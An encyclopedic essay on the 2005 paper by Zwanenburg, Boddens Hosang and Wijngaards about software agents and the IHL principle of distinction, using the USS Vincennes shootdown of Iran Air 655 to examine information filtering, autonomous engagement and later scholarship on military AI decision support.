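# "Humans, Agents and International Humanitarian Law": the 2005 paper by Zwanenburg, Boddens Hosang and Wijngaards on software agents and target discrimination

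## The 2005 paper, its authors and the rules of war it applies

In *Humans, Agents and International Humanitarian Law*, a nine-page workshop paper from 2005, Zwanenburg, Boddens Hosang and Wijngaards asked how using software agents to inform, plan or carry out attacks affects the duty to distinguish military from civilian targets. They concluded that operating a complex weapons platform on a modern battlefield requires extensive automation. But they also concluded that decisions to attack depend so heavily on the particular case that an agent using criteria fixed in advance may be unable to resolve the legal questions involved.

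The duty is part of international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight, regardless of who was right to go to war. To see how the duty would fare, Zwanenburg, Boddens Hosang and Wijngaards imagined software agents aboard the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

Marten Zwanenburg and Hans Boddens Hosang were lawyers in the Directorate of Legal Affairs of the Dutch Ministry of Defence. Niek Wijngaards was an agent researcher at the Dutch research arm of Thales, the French defence and electronics company, and at the DECIS Lab in Delft. Zwanenburg was still at the ministry in 2007, when he and Lijnzaad thanked Boddens Hosang for comments on a draft of *Internationaal humanitair recht*, their Dutch textbook chapter on IHL (Lijnzaad and Zwanenburg, 2007). By 2023, Zwanenburg was Professor of Military Law at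 the University of Amsterdam and the Netherlands Defence Academy, and he helped organise the Asser Institute's *DILEMA 2023 Conference* (2023), a meeting in The Hague on law, ethics and military AI.

Zwanenburg still writes and speaks about military AI. The University of Amsterdam lists a 2025 policy brief, written with three colleagues, on controlling military AI through rules of engagement, the orders that set out when, where and how a military may use force. It also lists a November 2025 talk at West Point on the legal problems of states sharing data to train and test military AI.

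### A paper on war at a workshop on contracts

The paper appeared at the Workshop on the Law and Electronic Agents (LEA 2005), which met alongside the International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law (ICAIL) in Bologna in June 2005. In the call for papers, which the law-and-technology network LEFIS reposted in *Deadline Extension to LEA05* (2005), the organisers invited work on the legal personality of agents, contracts that agents conclude, liability for damage, data protection, copyright and patents, computer crime and dispute resolution, but listed no military topics. They also limited papers to about 25,000 characters, which helps to explain why the paper raises more questions than it answers.

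They knew the workshop's usual literature. On the civilian law of agents, they cited a contribution to the 2004 workshop and an article on electronic contracts by Emily Weitzenböck, who sat on the 2005 programme committee. They turned from civilian law to war because they considered harm in civilian life usually reversible. A court can declare a contract void, and a buyer can return goods. Harm in war may be permanent, and their examples were human suffering, loss of life, and the destruction of natural resources and cultural heritage.

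This argument implies, though the paper does not say so, that the law has to act mainly through duties that apply before a weapon fires. If nobody can undo the harm, remedies after the event matter much less than they do in contract and tort, which rely mainly on them. IHL has two sets of such prior duties, precautions in attack and the review of new weapons, and the paper mentions only the second.

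### What counts as an agent

The paper defines an agent as an autonomous entity that interacts with other agents, objects and services around it. An agent can be pure software or have a robot body, and it may or may not be able to move from one computer to another. The authors had in mind the Internet programs of their day, which could find information, negotiate and buy a book, and robots that played football. Armed forces were interested in agents as one way to build the links needed for "network-centric warfare", the American doctrine of connecting sensors, commanders and weapons so closely that dispersed units can share one picture of the battle and coordinate themselves.

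Zwanenburg and colleagues gave agents three roles:

- **Information provision.** The agent filters and combines data for a commander who has too much of it and too little time. The authors' civilian comparison is a program that searches the Internet for the best price.
- **Decision making.** The agent generates goals, plans or schedules, and a commander uses it as a tactical decision-support tool, with more or less autonomy.
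- **Action execution.** The agent acts by itself, and may control weapons. The example is the unmanned combat aircraft. Human operators flew these remotely in 2005, as they did the Predator that killed six suspected terrorists in Yemen in 2002, but the authors expected the next generation to be fully autonomous.

Zwanenburg, Boddens Hosang and Wijngaards acknowledged that one agent may fill several roles, but they distinguished the roles to show what follows from each kind of involvement. An agent in either of the first two roles would now be called a decision-support system, which is software that gives people assessments or recommendations for an attack but does not itself apply force. An agent in the third role is an autonomous weapon system if, once activated, it selects and engages targets without further human intervention.

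*Lethality and Autonomous Robots* (2007), a Georgia Institute of Technology paper by Arkin and Moshkina, classifies armed robots by who decides to fire. It distinguishes a robot that extends a soldier, who keeps every decision about lethal force, from a robot that makes such decisions itself. This scheme has no category for a program that controls no weapon but determines what the person who fires sees. Zwanenburg, Boddens Hosang and Wijngaards gave such programs their own category. Scholars were slow to take it up, and in 2023 the organisers of the Asser Institute conference wrote that the debate about AI in weapons had gone on for many years but had turned to decision support "more recently".

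### The rules on attack

Most of the law in the paper comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the four Geneva Conventions of 1949. The authors point out that the United States has never ratified it, although American forces accept the core duties below as customary law. IHL applies only during armed conflict, which has no single authoritative definition. The authors note the American lawyer Michael Schmitt's view that the test should be an operation's consequences rather than who carries it out, but they set the question aside because military agents usually operate where there is a physical confrontation.

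Article 48 of the Protocol sets out the basic rule that the parties must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct their operations only against combatants and military objectives. Lawyers call this the principle of distinction. Zwanenburg and colleagues call it "discrimination", a term that Wood (2025) notes in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* is more common outside legal writing. Some analysts hold that the two words refer to separate requirements, but the paper uses "discrimination" for the Article 48 duty. Article 51(2) adds that civilians may not be the object of attack. They lose this protection while they take a direct part in hostilities.

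Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An object's status can therefore change from one day to the next. A bridge may meet both conditions while an armoured column is approaching and fail them a week later.

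States disagree about how broad the definition is. On the narrow reading, which the authors drew from the commentary of the International Committee of the Red Cross and the practice of many states, a potential or indeterminate advantage is not enough, and targets relatively far from actual military operations may not be attacked. The United States and some other states hold a broader reading that also includes "war-sustaining" objects. The usual example is an oil industry whose exports pay for the war.

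The authors called the interpretation of Article 52 centrally important for agents, but they did not say which reading an agent should apply or who should choose it. This is a practical problem because a program that sorts objects into military and civilian needs some version of the answer before it runs, while human staff can leave the question open until a refinery appears on a target list. Two allies who share the program may also want different versions.

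Proportionality applies once a target has passed these tests. IHL allows attacks on lawful targets even though they will sometimes harm civilians nearby, but it bans an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The authors state this principle briefly and return to it once, in connection with autonomous engagement. They insist on the order of the two steps. An attacker must establish that the target is a military objective before weighing harm against advantage, because no advantage, however large, makes it lawful to attack a civilian object.

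Under Article 57, on precautions in attack, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. *Targeting people* (Brehm 2019), a briefing for diplomats negotiating on weapons, summarises related duties: to choose weapons, tactics and targets to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, to be able to assess that harm beforehand, and to suspend or cancel an attack that would be disproportionate. In case of doubt, the attacker must presume that a person is protected.

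Zwanenburg and colleagues discussed Articles 48, 51 and 52, which govern what an attacker may aim at, and proportionality, for which they gave no article number. They never cited Article 57, which governs how hard an attacker must try to find out what the target is, or named a principle of precaution. This omission is odd, because much of what they wrote about commanders concerns precautions. They wrote that information agents would let a commander determine more precisely whether an attack endangers civilians, and that fewer mistakes would then be legally excusable. This describes a change in what is feasible, which is the standard Article 57 uses. Their argument holds without Article 57, but it is easier to state and test with it.

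### Why armed forces and suppliers should care

The authors gave two legal reasons for studying agents under IHL before buying them. The first is criminal responsibility. If using agents leads to violations, the users may be prosecuted for war crimes. Others may be too, because the Statute of the International Criminal Court also covers people who facilitate a war crime by providing the means for it.

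This threat to suppliers is weaker than the paper suggests. Article 25 of the Statute covers those who provide the means "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, and a company that sells a targeting aid will rarely have that purpose. Users are also partly protected, because the Statute's war crime of attacking civilians requires that the attack on them be intentional. An officer misled by faulty software would normally not be guilty of it. Criminal law therefore applies much more readily to the deliberate misuse of agents than to honest mistakes, which are the subject of most of the paper.

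The second reason, which is better founded, is the duty to review new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which the authors did not cite by number, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The authors argued that this mattered commercially because the industry saw the military as an important market for agents, and a state would have a strong reason not to buy an agent if it expected violations after its review.

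An unmanned aircraft that fires missiles clearly needs such a review. It is less clear whether a program that only filters or recommends needs one, and the paper does not address the question. Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan of the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt addressed it for large language models at the Asser Institute conference. She argued that models used by the military would most likely count as decision-support systems, which the duty arguably covers, but that the legal questions differ with design and use, since some models would affect targeting directly and others only indirectly or not at all. On that view, it is open to dispute whether Article 36 covers two of the three roles in the 2005 paper.

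### Reception

Wolf Legal Publishers in Nijmegen published the proceedings as the fifth volume of the *IAAIL Workshop Series* (Leenes and Verheij, 2005). Few military lawyers are likely to have looked for a paper on targeting in a book called *The Law of Electronic Agents*. Searches for the title and the authors' names bring up no later work that cites the paper, though they can miss the reference lists of printed books.

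Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, set out to build something the Dutch authors doubted would work, so his work is the natural place to look for a reply. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin 2009), the final report on a project for the US Army, describes an "artificial conscience" that holds a robot to limits drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. He gives the details in a 2007 technical report and a 2009 book. His short 2007 paper with Moshkina has five references, all to robotics or survey methods. In a later article, Arkin used the Vincennes case and the idea of scenario fulfilment, which means reading new information so that it fits the situation one already expects, but he credited the American political scientist Scott Sagan. The Dutch authors took the idea from the investigations of the shooting, so they and Arkin could have used it without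 any contact.

The paper anticipated later debates, but no influence on them can be shown. The British roboticist Sharkey (2009) wrote about lethal robots and "the Problem of Discrimination", and warned that autonomous weapons could breach the principles of distinction and proportionality. According to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, the US Department of Defense issued its first formal policy on autonomy in weapons in 2012, and states began to discuss such weapons at the United Nations in 2014, nine years after the Bologna workshop. The argument over distinction continues. Wood contends that critics who think autonomous weapons cannot comply with the principle have misunderstood it and define the weapons too broadly.

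## Agents that filter information for a commander: the USS Vincennes case

In July 1988 the USS Vincennes was in the Persian Gulf to protect shipping during the war between Iran and Iraq. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that links a long-range radar to computers able to track hundreds of ships and aircraft at once. Zwanenburg and colleagues asked what would have happened on the day the ship shot down Iran Air Flight 655 if Aegis had made more use of agents, especially agents that select what a commander sees. Their account of the incident is brief, but it can be checked against the official inquiry, the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of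 Staff, reviewed his findings.

### The morning of 3 July 1988

At about seven o'clock, Iranian time, the crew of the American frigate Elmer Montgomery saw seven Iranian gunboats approaching a Pakistani merchant ship, and soon counted thirteen. The cruiser Vincennes went north to investigate. One of the boats fired on the cruiser's helicopter, the two American ships closed in, and at 10:13 they opened fire. The Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters during the fight.

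Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai at 10:17, 27 minutes late. Civil and military aircraft shared the airport, and Iran had moved at least one F-14 fighter there eight days earlier. The cruiser USS Vincennes detected the airliner on radar almost at once, from 47 nautical miles away.

At about 10:20 the crew member responsible for identifying contacts announced a possible F-14, after receiving a military reply on the ship's IFF ("identification friend or foe") equipment. IFF sends a radio query, and an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. Any aircraft can answer in Mode III, but airliners do not carry Mode II. The reply was code 1100 in Mode II, which American intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s.

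The reply did not come from the airliner and could have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas airport. To query an aircraft, the operator placed a "range gate" over its position, and the equipment picked up replies from there. He had selected flight 655 as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen moved with the aircraft, but the gate stayed over the airport because he had to move it by hand and did not. Radio signals were travelling unusually far that morning, so a reply from the airport could have reached the ship.

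Meanwhile one of the ship's two guns jammed. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the boats. Books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the combat information centre, where the crew ran the battle. One officer said the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and the commanding officer, Captain W. C. Rogers, acknowledged this. The ship broadcast repeated warnings on the military and international distress frequencies, but nobody answered. Fogarty thought the pilots were probably not listening because they were busy climbing and talking to two air traffic control centres.

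Rogers had told his superiors that he would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away, but he did not fire at that distance. At about 15 miles, the tactical information coordinator, who passed data on contacts to the senior officers, began to report that the aircraft was descending, when it was actually climbing. Rogers turned the firing key at 10:24:05, 20 to 30 seconds after the first report. Two missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, eight miles from the ship. All of the roughly 290 people aboard died.

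### Where the paper and the inquiry differ

Zwanenburg and colleagues and the US Department of Defense report give nearly the same account of the displays. According to Zwanenburg and colleagues, the main screens showed contacts and their tracks, the crew had to call up altitude and speed on separate screens, and no screen showed a rate of change, so operators had to work out for themselves whether an aircraft was climbing. The Department of Defense report says more specifically that the large screens could show a contact's course and speed but not its current altitude. Crowe recommended examining a way to add "ascending" or "descending" to those screens.

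The paper attributes the military IFF reply to an actual F-14 on the runway, but Fogarty did not establish that, and an F-4 fighter or a C-130 transport could also have sent it. The paper also calls the gate one of the main causes of the misidentification. Fogarty thought that the false reply convinced two key operators that they were watching an F-14, but Crowe did not consider it a critical error, because without it the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way.

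The most important difference concerns trust. Zwanenburg and colleagues wrote that the investigations found scenario fulfilment combined with a false trust in the technology. The American report certainly describes scenario fulfilment. Fogarty called in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist because the crew's memories did not match the ship's data tapes. From their analysis, he concluded that the coordinator, already sure the aircraft was an F-14, had unconsciously distorted what he read to fit an attack. Fogarty also allowed that the coordinator might simply have confused range with altitude. A crew member on the frigate Sides, which took no part in the gunfight, thought the same contact was a pilgrim flight.

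False trust in the technology is much harder to find there. Apart from the stray IFF reply, the ship's data were right, but the crew believed one another instead. Rogers's air-defence adviser passed on the report of a descent without checking the console in front of him, and testified that he had no reason to doubt colleagues he knew to be reliable. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on his system's information. This matters for the paper's argument because a crew that disbelieves accurate data needs a different remedy from one that trusts its screens too much.

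### What should an agent have shown the crew?

Zwanenburg and colleagues imagined an agent on the Vincennes that chose what to display. They asked whether it should have shown the IFF mode, or instead the aircraft's track, its airspeed and whether it was climbing or descending. They added that, since the attacks of 11 September 2001, the agent would also have to allow for an airliner being used as a weapon. They concluded that the relevant information varies with the circumstances and that nobody can specify it uniformly for every scenario.

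The table compares the three possibilities. The entries for flight 655 and most of those for the F-14 come from the US Department of Defense report. The last column assumes that a hijacked airliner performs like the Airbus and that the hijacker wants to look normal for as long as possible.

| | Flight 655, as recorded | An attacking F-14 | A hijacked airliner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Identification mode** | Mode III only | Mode II, Mode III or no reply | Mode III, or no reply |
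| **Altitude trend** | Steady climb | Climbing, level or descending | Normal until the final dive |
| **Speed** | About 380 knots | 350–400 knots on patrol, 500–550 in an air-to-air intercept | 350–370 knots climbing, 450–460 cruising |
| **Track** | In its airway, heading for the ship | Heading for the ship, possibly along an airway | In its airway until it turns towards its target |

Speed is almost no help in telling an airliner from a fighter, because flight 655 was flying as fast as an F-14 on patrol. A Mode II reply would point to a military aircraft, but its absence would not rule one out, because Iranian military aircraft sometimes used Mode III and followed civilian air routes, and the F-4s that threatened American ships in April 1988 gave no reply at all. A descent would be worrying, but an aircraft could attack without descending. Crowe noted that one at 13,000 feet and nine miles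 was already low enough.

The climb, the Mode III reply and the airway together make a fairly good case that flight 655 was an airliner, but they don't show who was flying it. Until the hijacker turns or dives, the first and last columns can be identical, so any rule that uses only these four kinds of data gives the same result for both aircraft. If the crew hold fire on flight 655 under such a rule, they must also let the hijacked airliner come closer. More detail on the screen would not help them tell the two apart. They would need information from outside the ship, such as word from air traffic control.

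The crew of the USS Vincennes had to consider the risk of suicide attacks well before 2001. In orders for the Gulf dated 1986, the United States warned its forces that a suicide attack was the most serious threat and would most likely come from a craft that behaved normally until the last moment.

The paper is less convincing about the actual case. It presents a choice between IFF mode and flight behaviour, but a screen can show both, and here both suggested a civilian aircraft. The ship's main computers matched each IFF reply to a track, and for flight 655 they held only Mode III. An agent that displayed only matched replies would have kept the false one off the screen. It could also have shown "climbing" beside the contact and sounded an alert when someone reported a descent over the internal circuit. Nobody can know whether this would have saved the airliner. Crist thought that the report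 of a rapid descent may have been pivotal, while Crowe doubted that altitude alone would have been decisive.

### Less room for mistakes

The paper concludes that using agents to filter information leaves a commander less room for mistakes, because the law judges a decision to attack on the information available at the time, even if a tribunal later knows more.

That argument depends on the meaning of "available". Consoles throughout the Vincennes's combat information centre showed the aircraft's correct altitude, but Rogers was told that it was descending. Fogarty judged him on the information "available to and used by" him and found that he had acted prudently. Crowe added that nobody can double-check every piece of data in combat. Both applied a lenient test, but they were looking for negligence and assessing conduct under American rules of engagement, so their findings do not settle the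 question under IHL.

Under that test, an agent narrows a commander's latitude only for the data it shows him. It may even widen his latitude for the data it leaves out, because he can answer that he never saw them. A strict test counts everything in the ship's computers as available. Under it, Rogers had little latitude in 1988, and an agent would hardly change his position. The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target suggests a test in between, which counts data as available if someone could have checked them in time. The adviser needed only to glance at his own console to check the data. Rogers had about three minutes and forty seconds from learning of the threat to deciding, and spent much of it on the gunboats.

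Recent writers disagree about whether the standard will tighten. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanization and Objectivization* (2026), a book chapter, concludes that AI is likely to make some of the vaguer elements of distinction, proportionality and precautions more objective, which fits the expectation in the 2005 paper. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns instead that protection for civilians will gradually weaken as states accept reduced human judgement and treat a program's probabilities as a substitute for legal assessment. Both could happen if a court expects more of a commander who has good software while his own headquarters, satisfied with the software's score, expects less.

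### What the filter leaves out

The second consequence is that commanders will rely increasingly on indirect, filtered information, which may leave out legally relevant facts. Zwanenburg and colleagues traced the weakness of Aegis to its design for the open ocean, where its makers did not expect stray civilians. Fogarty likewise said that the Navy's tools for telling hostile from friendly aircraft came mainly from that setting.

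His report contains an example that the paper could have used. Flight 655's airway was 20 miles wide, but the screen in front of Rogers's air-defence adviser showed it as a single line, drawn slightly west of the true centre. Rogers counted it as suspicious that the aircraft was three or four miles off the centreline, because he believed that airliners normally stayed on it. The aircraft was well inside its airway, and the screen would have shown this if whoever set up the display had drawn the airway as a strip. Leaving out the width matters little for navigation, but it removes the most important information for deciding whether an aircraft is civilian, and a commander who does not know that the width is missing cannot ask about it.

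In a coalition, one agent may filter information for commanders whose states have accepted different treaties. "Humans, Agents and International Humanitarian Law" describes such agents as likely to be American. An agent that follows the broad American reading of "military objective" might list a distant oil refinery as a target, and an officer whose state reads the term narrowly would not learn that the listing depends on a legal interpretation his government rejects. The agent could avoid this by showing the facts behind each classification or by keeping a separate rule set for each state, but either solution would reduce the time the filter saves.

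Sharing data can also cause trouble when the partners are bound by the same law. Two British warships joined the Americans' data link, Link 11, while flight 655 was in the air. The Vincennes had first labelled the airliner track 4474 and then changed the number to 4131. HMS Manchester used 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. An operator on the Vincennes called up 4474 for five seconds, while that distant aircraft was flying at 448 knots. Crew members later remembered the airliner flying at 445 or 450 knots, a speed it never reached. Fogarty found that tracks had not been confused over the link, but the remembered speeds are close enough to 448 knots to leave some doubt.

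### Arkin's opposite lesson

Ronald Arkin found the same incident encouraging. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he gave six reasons to expect that robots could one day behave better in war than soldiers do. The fourth is that they could avoid scenario fulfilment, which he described as a form of "premature cognitive closure" that people suffer under stress. A machine does not feel that stress, so it need not make the same mistake. Fogarty's evidence gives Arkin some support, since the computers tracked the climb correctly while several crew members reported or remembered a descent.

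People can write their expectations into a machine before any stress begins, as the Vincennes's own orders illustrate. Guidance for American forces in the Gulf required all tracks originating in Iran to be labelled "unknown assumed enemy", and Crist later ordered a correction. A program applying that rule would have labelled flight 655 an assumed enemy from its first seconds in the air, even with no stress involved. The designers of Aegis also made an assumption when they did not account for civilians. Zwanenburg and colleagues similarly thought that automation in general would shift the dilemmas from the captain and crew to the designers and engineers.

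This is consistent with Arkin's claim, which is only that robots "need not" be vulnerable. Engineers can look for an assumption in software and test it in peacetime, which is an advantage over an assumption in a frightened operator's head. But if they miss it, the same mistake will occur on every ship that uses the software. Assumptions are harder to find in software trained on past data, because nobody wrote them down.

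Another of Arkin's six reasons may fit the Vincennes better. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can wait when identification is uncertain. Rogers fired largely because he feared for his ship and for the Elmer Montgomery, and an unmanned vessel could have let the aircraft come closer. This reason supports taking the crew off the ship rather than giving them a filtering agent, because a crew advised by an agent would still be under threat and have reason to hurry.

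### Today's decision-support systems

Current decision-support systems filter information and also recommend targets or plans. The paper's discussion of commanders is almost entirely about what they see, and it hardly analyses recommendations. Recommendations create an extra problem because a commander cannot check one without first recovering the data behind it, whereas he can at least reason about an incomplete picture.

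According to the ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), such systems are now fully integrated into armed conflicts, and they affect how the law applies by structuring what decision-makers can "foresee, compare and justify". This extends the concern about filters in the 2005 paper from the identification of a target to the whole assessment of an attack.

Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, wrote that United States forces bombed a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, killing at least 157 people, including 120 schoolchildren and at least 26 staff, and wounding at least 95 others. The strike and its toll are well documented, but AI's role is less certain. Press reports pointed to the use of AI, and by mid-July the Department of Defense had issued no official statement.

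Internal American investigations suggest that outdated data led to the Minab school being identified as a military base, according to New York Times reporting summarised in Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike*. The internal report attributes the mistake to human error and denies that the technology caused it. The Völkerrechtsblog article questions whether human error and technology can be separated, because targeting systems shape how people process intelligence. This objection is sound, but it does not show that a program selected the school.

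In both the Vincennes and Minab cases, people took old information for current information. In 1988 the range gate returned data from a place that the airliner had already left, and in 2026 the targeting data described a building's former use. A filtering agent could help by showing when each item was last confirmed, which takes little space on a screen. It could also do harm by merging old and new items into one assessment stated with confidence, because a reader would then be less likely to notice the problem than someone with the separate files.

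*Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) divides the use of these systems into legal qualification, classification, and identification or location, and considers precautions at each stage. Its main example is Israel's reported use of the systems Lavender and Where's Daddy? in Gaza. The same stages distinguish two errors in the Vincennes case. The misplaced gate was an error of identification, because the reply belonged to another aircraft. More careful use of the IFF equipment would not have corrected the "assumed enemy" rule, which was an error of classification.

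Two University of Amsterdam theses address this subject. Klonowska's *Techno-legal tinkering in war* (2026) examines AI decision-support systems and IHL, and Taylor Woodcock's thesis, defended in March 2026, covers AI, warfare and international law. In an interview published by the university, *AI in warfare is reshaping international law* (2026), Woodcock said that most AI remains a black box, which makes it hard for people to intervene, and that people often rely on it uncritically because they regard it as objective. Policy discussion has moved more slowly. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, observed that international talks had long dealt with autonomous weapons and now needed to consider how decision-support systems fit in.

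*AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* lists cognitive bias, system error and speed as things that can distort human oversight. All three were present on the Vincennes, but the bias was unusual because the coordinator contradicted a machine that was right. Woodcock is concerned with automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine produces. Training crews to defer to the display would reduce errors like the coordinator's but make automation bias more likely. A safer habit is to check a report against a source that did not produce it. On the Vincennes, that source was the altitude reading on the adviser's console. At Minab, it would have had to be independent of the outdated data, such as a recent image of the building.

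## Agents that decide on and carry out attacks

An agent that filters information leaves the decision to attack with a commander. Zwanenburg and colleagues had deeper doubts about agents that make the decision or fire the weapon themselves. They never set those doubts out as a formal argument, but their remarks on Article 52, proportionality and Aegis supply one:

1. An attacker must first find that the target is a military objective.
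2. That finding depends on the circumstances at the time, above all for objects with both civilian and military uses.
3. The attacker must then weigh the expected civilian losses against the military advantage, and comparing numbers of deaths cannot settle the matter.
4. Agents decide by general criteria that people fixed in advance.

Zwanenburg, Boddens Hosang and Wijngaards concluded that decisions to attack pose dilemmas that "may defy resolution" by autonomous agents, but they did not claim that such agents would be unlawful or impossible to build. They called it an open question whether agents could learn to tell civilian from military targets, and added that people find this hard too.

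Zwanenburg and colleagues had thin evidence about the limits of automation. They relied on a 2003 article in the *IBM Systems Journal* about self-managing computer systems, according to which people must stay involved in all but the simplest and most predictable tasks. They thought this was at least as true of command decisions, but the only military system they examined was Aegis.

### Two airliners

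Operators could raise or lower the level at which Aegis engaged targets by itself. Zwanenburg and colleagues thought that in autonomous mode the system might not have fired on flight 655, because its computers had accurate data that the crew missed.

That depends on the rule in the program, because two programs with the same correct data could have acted differently. One that fired on any "assumed enemy" at Captain Rogers's announced limit of 20 nautical miles would have shot the airliner down before anyone reported a descent. One that required a military IFF reply matched to the aircraft's own track would never have fired.

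The authors then asked whether such a system would have engaged the airliners hijacked on 11 September 2001, and how it could have reached a decision that would survive legal review. An aircraft's use as a weapon could make it a military objective, but the passengers remain civilians, and the attacker must weigh their deaths against the military advantage of shooting it down. This test differs from simply counting deaths, which would favour destroying an aircraft carrying several dozen passengers to save thousands of people on the ground.

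Shooting down the airliner that hit the Pentagon would have had a clear military advantage, because the Pentagon is a military headquarters. Shooting down the two that hit the World Trade Center would have saved far more people, but they were civilians, and it is debatable whether saving them counts as a military advantage. Counting lives therefore gives the clearest answer in the case where the legal test is hardest to apply. It was also far from clear that morning that there was an armed conflict for IHL to govern, a more basic problem that the authors did not raise.

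Human institutions have struggled with the same case. In February 2006, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked airliner. The judges held that killing innocent passengers to save others would treat them as mere objects. They were applying the German constitution rather than IHL, but their ruling suggests that the difficulty is not only in software. Engineers designing a system to handle such a hijacking would have had no agreed answer to program into it.

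### From the crew to the designers

The authors claim that more automation would "merely" have shifted the dilemmas to the designers of Aegis. This fits badly with their concession that an autonomous Aegis might have spared flight 655, because sparing the airliner would have saved some 290 lives.

The two claims are compatible if they concern different things. The report of a descent was a mistake of fact, which a computer avoids if it reads its own altitude data correctly. How much risk to accept from an aircraft that nobody can identify is a dilemma, and someone still has to choose a distance, a required level of certainty and a default for doubtful cases. With an autonomous system, engineers make those choices years earlier. They have the time, test data and legal advice that Rogers lacked, but they don't know what will be in the sky when the system is used.

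Legal responsibility does not shift to other people as easily as the dilemma does. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to verify targets. Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the British military manual extends this duty to anyone who has discretion in how the attack is carried out. That probably includes a staff officer who loads a target library for tomorrow's mission, but probably not an engineer who set a confidence threshold five years ago with no particular attack in mind. The captain may then have to answer for a choice that someone else made and that he may not know about.

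### Who has to find that the target is military?

One reply to the 2005 argument is that IHL binds the people who attack, so they, not the machine, must make the finding it requires, and the weapon need only carry out what they have lawfully decided. The legal scholar Tim McFarland argued along these lines in 2015, and Wood did so in 2025. Sari also quotes a later book in which McFarland found no explicit requirement that a person, rather than software, complete each step of targeting.

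The reply works well for a missile fired at a known bunker, because a person has already examined that bunker. It works less well for a weapon that searches for its own targets, because the person who launches it has judged only a category of target. Sari observes that a person can decide that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives without establishing that the object in front of a sensor is a launcher rather than a lorry.

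Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, divides the duty to verify a target into four elements:

- **Information gathering:** collecting evidence about the possible target and its surroundings.
- **Reliability assessment:** judging how far to trust that evidence.
- **Legal characterisation:** deciding whether something of this kind, in these circumstances, is a military objective.
- **Individuation:** confirming that the thing about to be hit is the thing that the other steps were about.

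The Vincennes crew failed at individuation, since an Iranian F-14 would have been a military objective.

Sari uses the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area and listens for radar, to show how people and machines can share these elements. The Harpy compares each signal with a stored library, dives on a match and breaks off if the radar stops transmitting. The operator has decided in advance that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives and has set how close a match must be. The Harpy gathers some of the information, checks the match and identifies the emitter as belonging to that category.

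His other example builds on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb that recognises targets in camera images. Sari imagines it searching an area for air-defence vehicles and self-propelled guns, ranking what it finds and choosing among them. The machine would decide more than the Harpy does, and with greater risk, because it relies on learned visual features that are only proxies for the legal criteria, while a hostile radar signal directly defines the Harpy's target category.

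The ICRC holds that people may never delegate legal assessments to a machine. Because nobody intervenes after activation, it concludes that the user must assess every possible strike when activating the weapon, for the whole area and the whole time the weapon is active. Sari objects that the duty to assess concerns the specific person or object under attack, so nobody can complete it until the weapon has found one. If only humans may perform every part of that duty, no weapon that selects its own targets could be lawful. Some scholars accept that result, but the ICRC does not.

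The objection is strong, but the ICRC has a partial answer. The duty is to do everything feasible, not to guarantee a result. An operator who sends a Harpy for one hour over a desert with no other radars may have ruled out civilian objects as reliably as someone who looks at each target. This is why the ICRC wants limits on target types, area and duration. The answer gets weaker as hours pass or as the area fills with things that resemble the target. No assessment made at activation could have been good enough over the Persian Gulf in 1988, when airliners and fighters were using the same airport.

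Sari himself holds that people must take part in verification where they can feasibly do it better than the machine. But where their involvement would slow an attack so much that its military advantage disappears, he would allow a sufficiently capable system to perform all four elements. An uncomfortable consequence is that the amount of human checking the law requires would depend partly on how fast armed forces choose to fight.

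### Recognition and judgement

Elliot Winter, another legal scholar, argued in 2020 that engineers may solve the problem of recognition but not that of judgement. A camera system may recognise a lorry every time, but the image doesn't show what the lorry is carrying, where it is going or what the enemy needs, and these determine whether destroying it offers a definite military advantage on a given day.

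For some targets, recognition is nearly enough to decide whether to attack. Since 1980, ships have carried the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that detects and fires on incoming missiles without further human input. An incoming missile is a military objective whatever the circumstances. Sari notes that armed forces have so far used automated weapons mostly against such targets, in places with few civilians. The second premise of the 2005 argument therefore applies fully only to objects that become military through their location, purpose or use.

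Proportionality is harder to automate because it always requires a judgement about value. Sari adds that nobody can estimate the civilian harm from a strike without knowing where the target is and what is near it, and with a searching weapon that information arrives only after launch. He sees three ways to deal with this. The weapon can send its data to a person who makes the assessment, which slows the attack. The weapon can make the assessment itself, but nearly all writers on the subject say current systems are not sophisticated enough. Or engineers can program it to break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians or civilian objects, which makes it much less useful.

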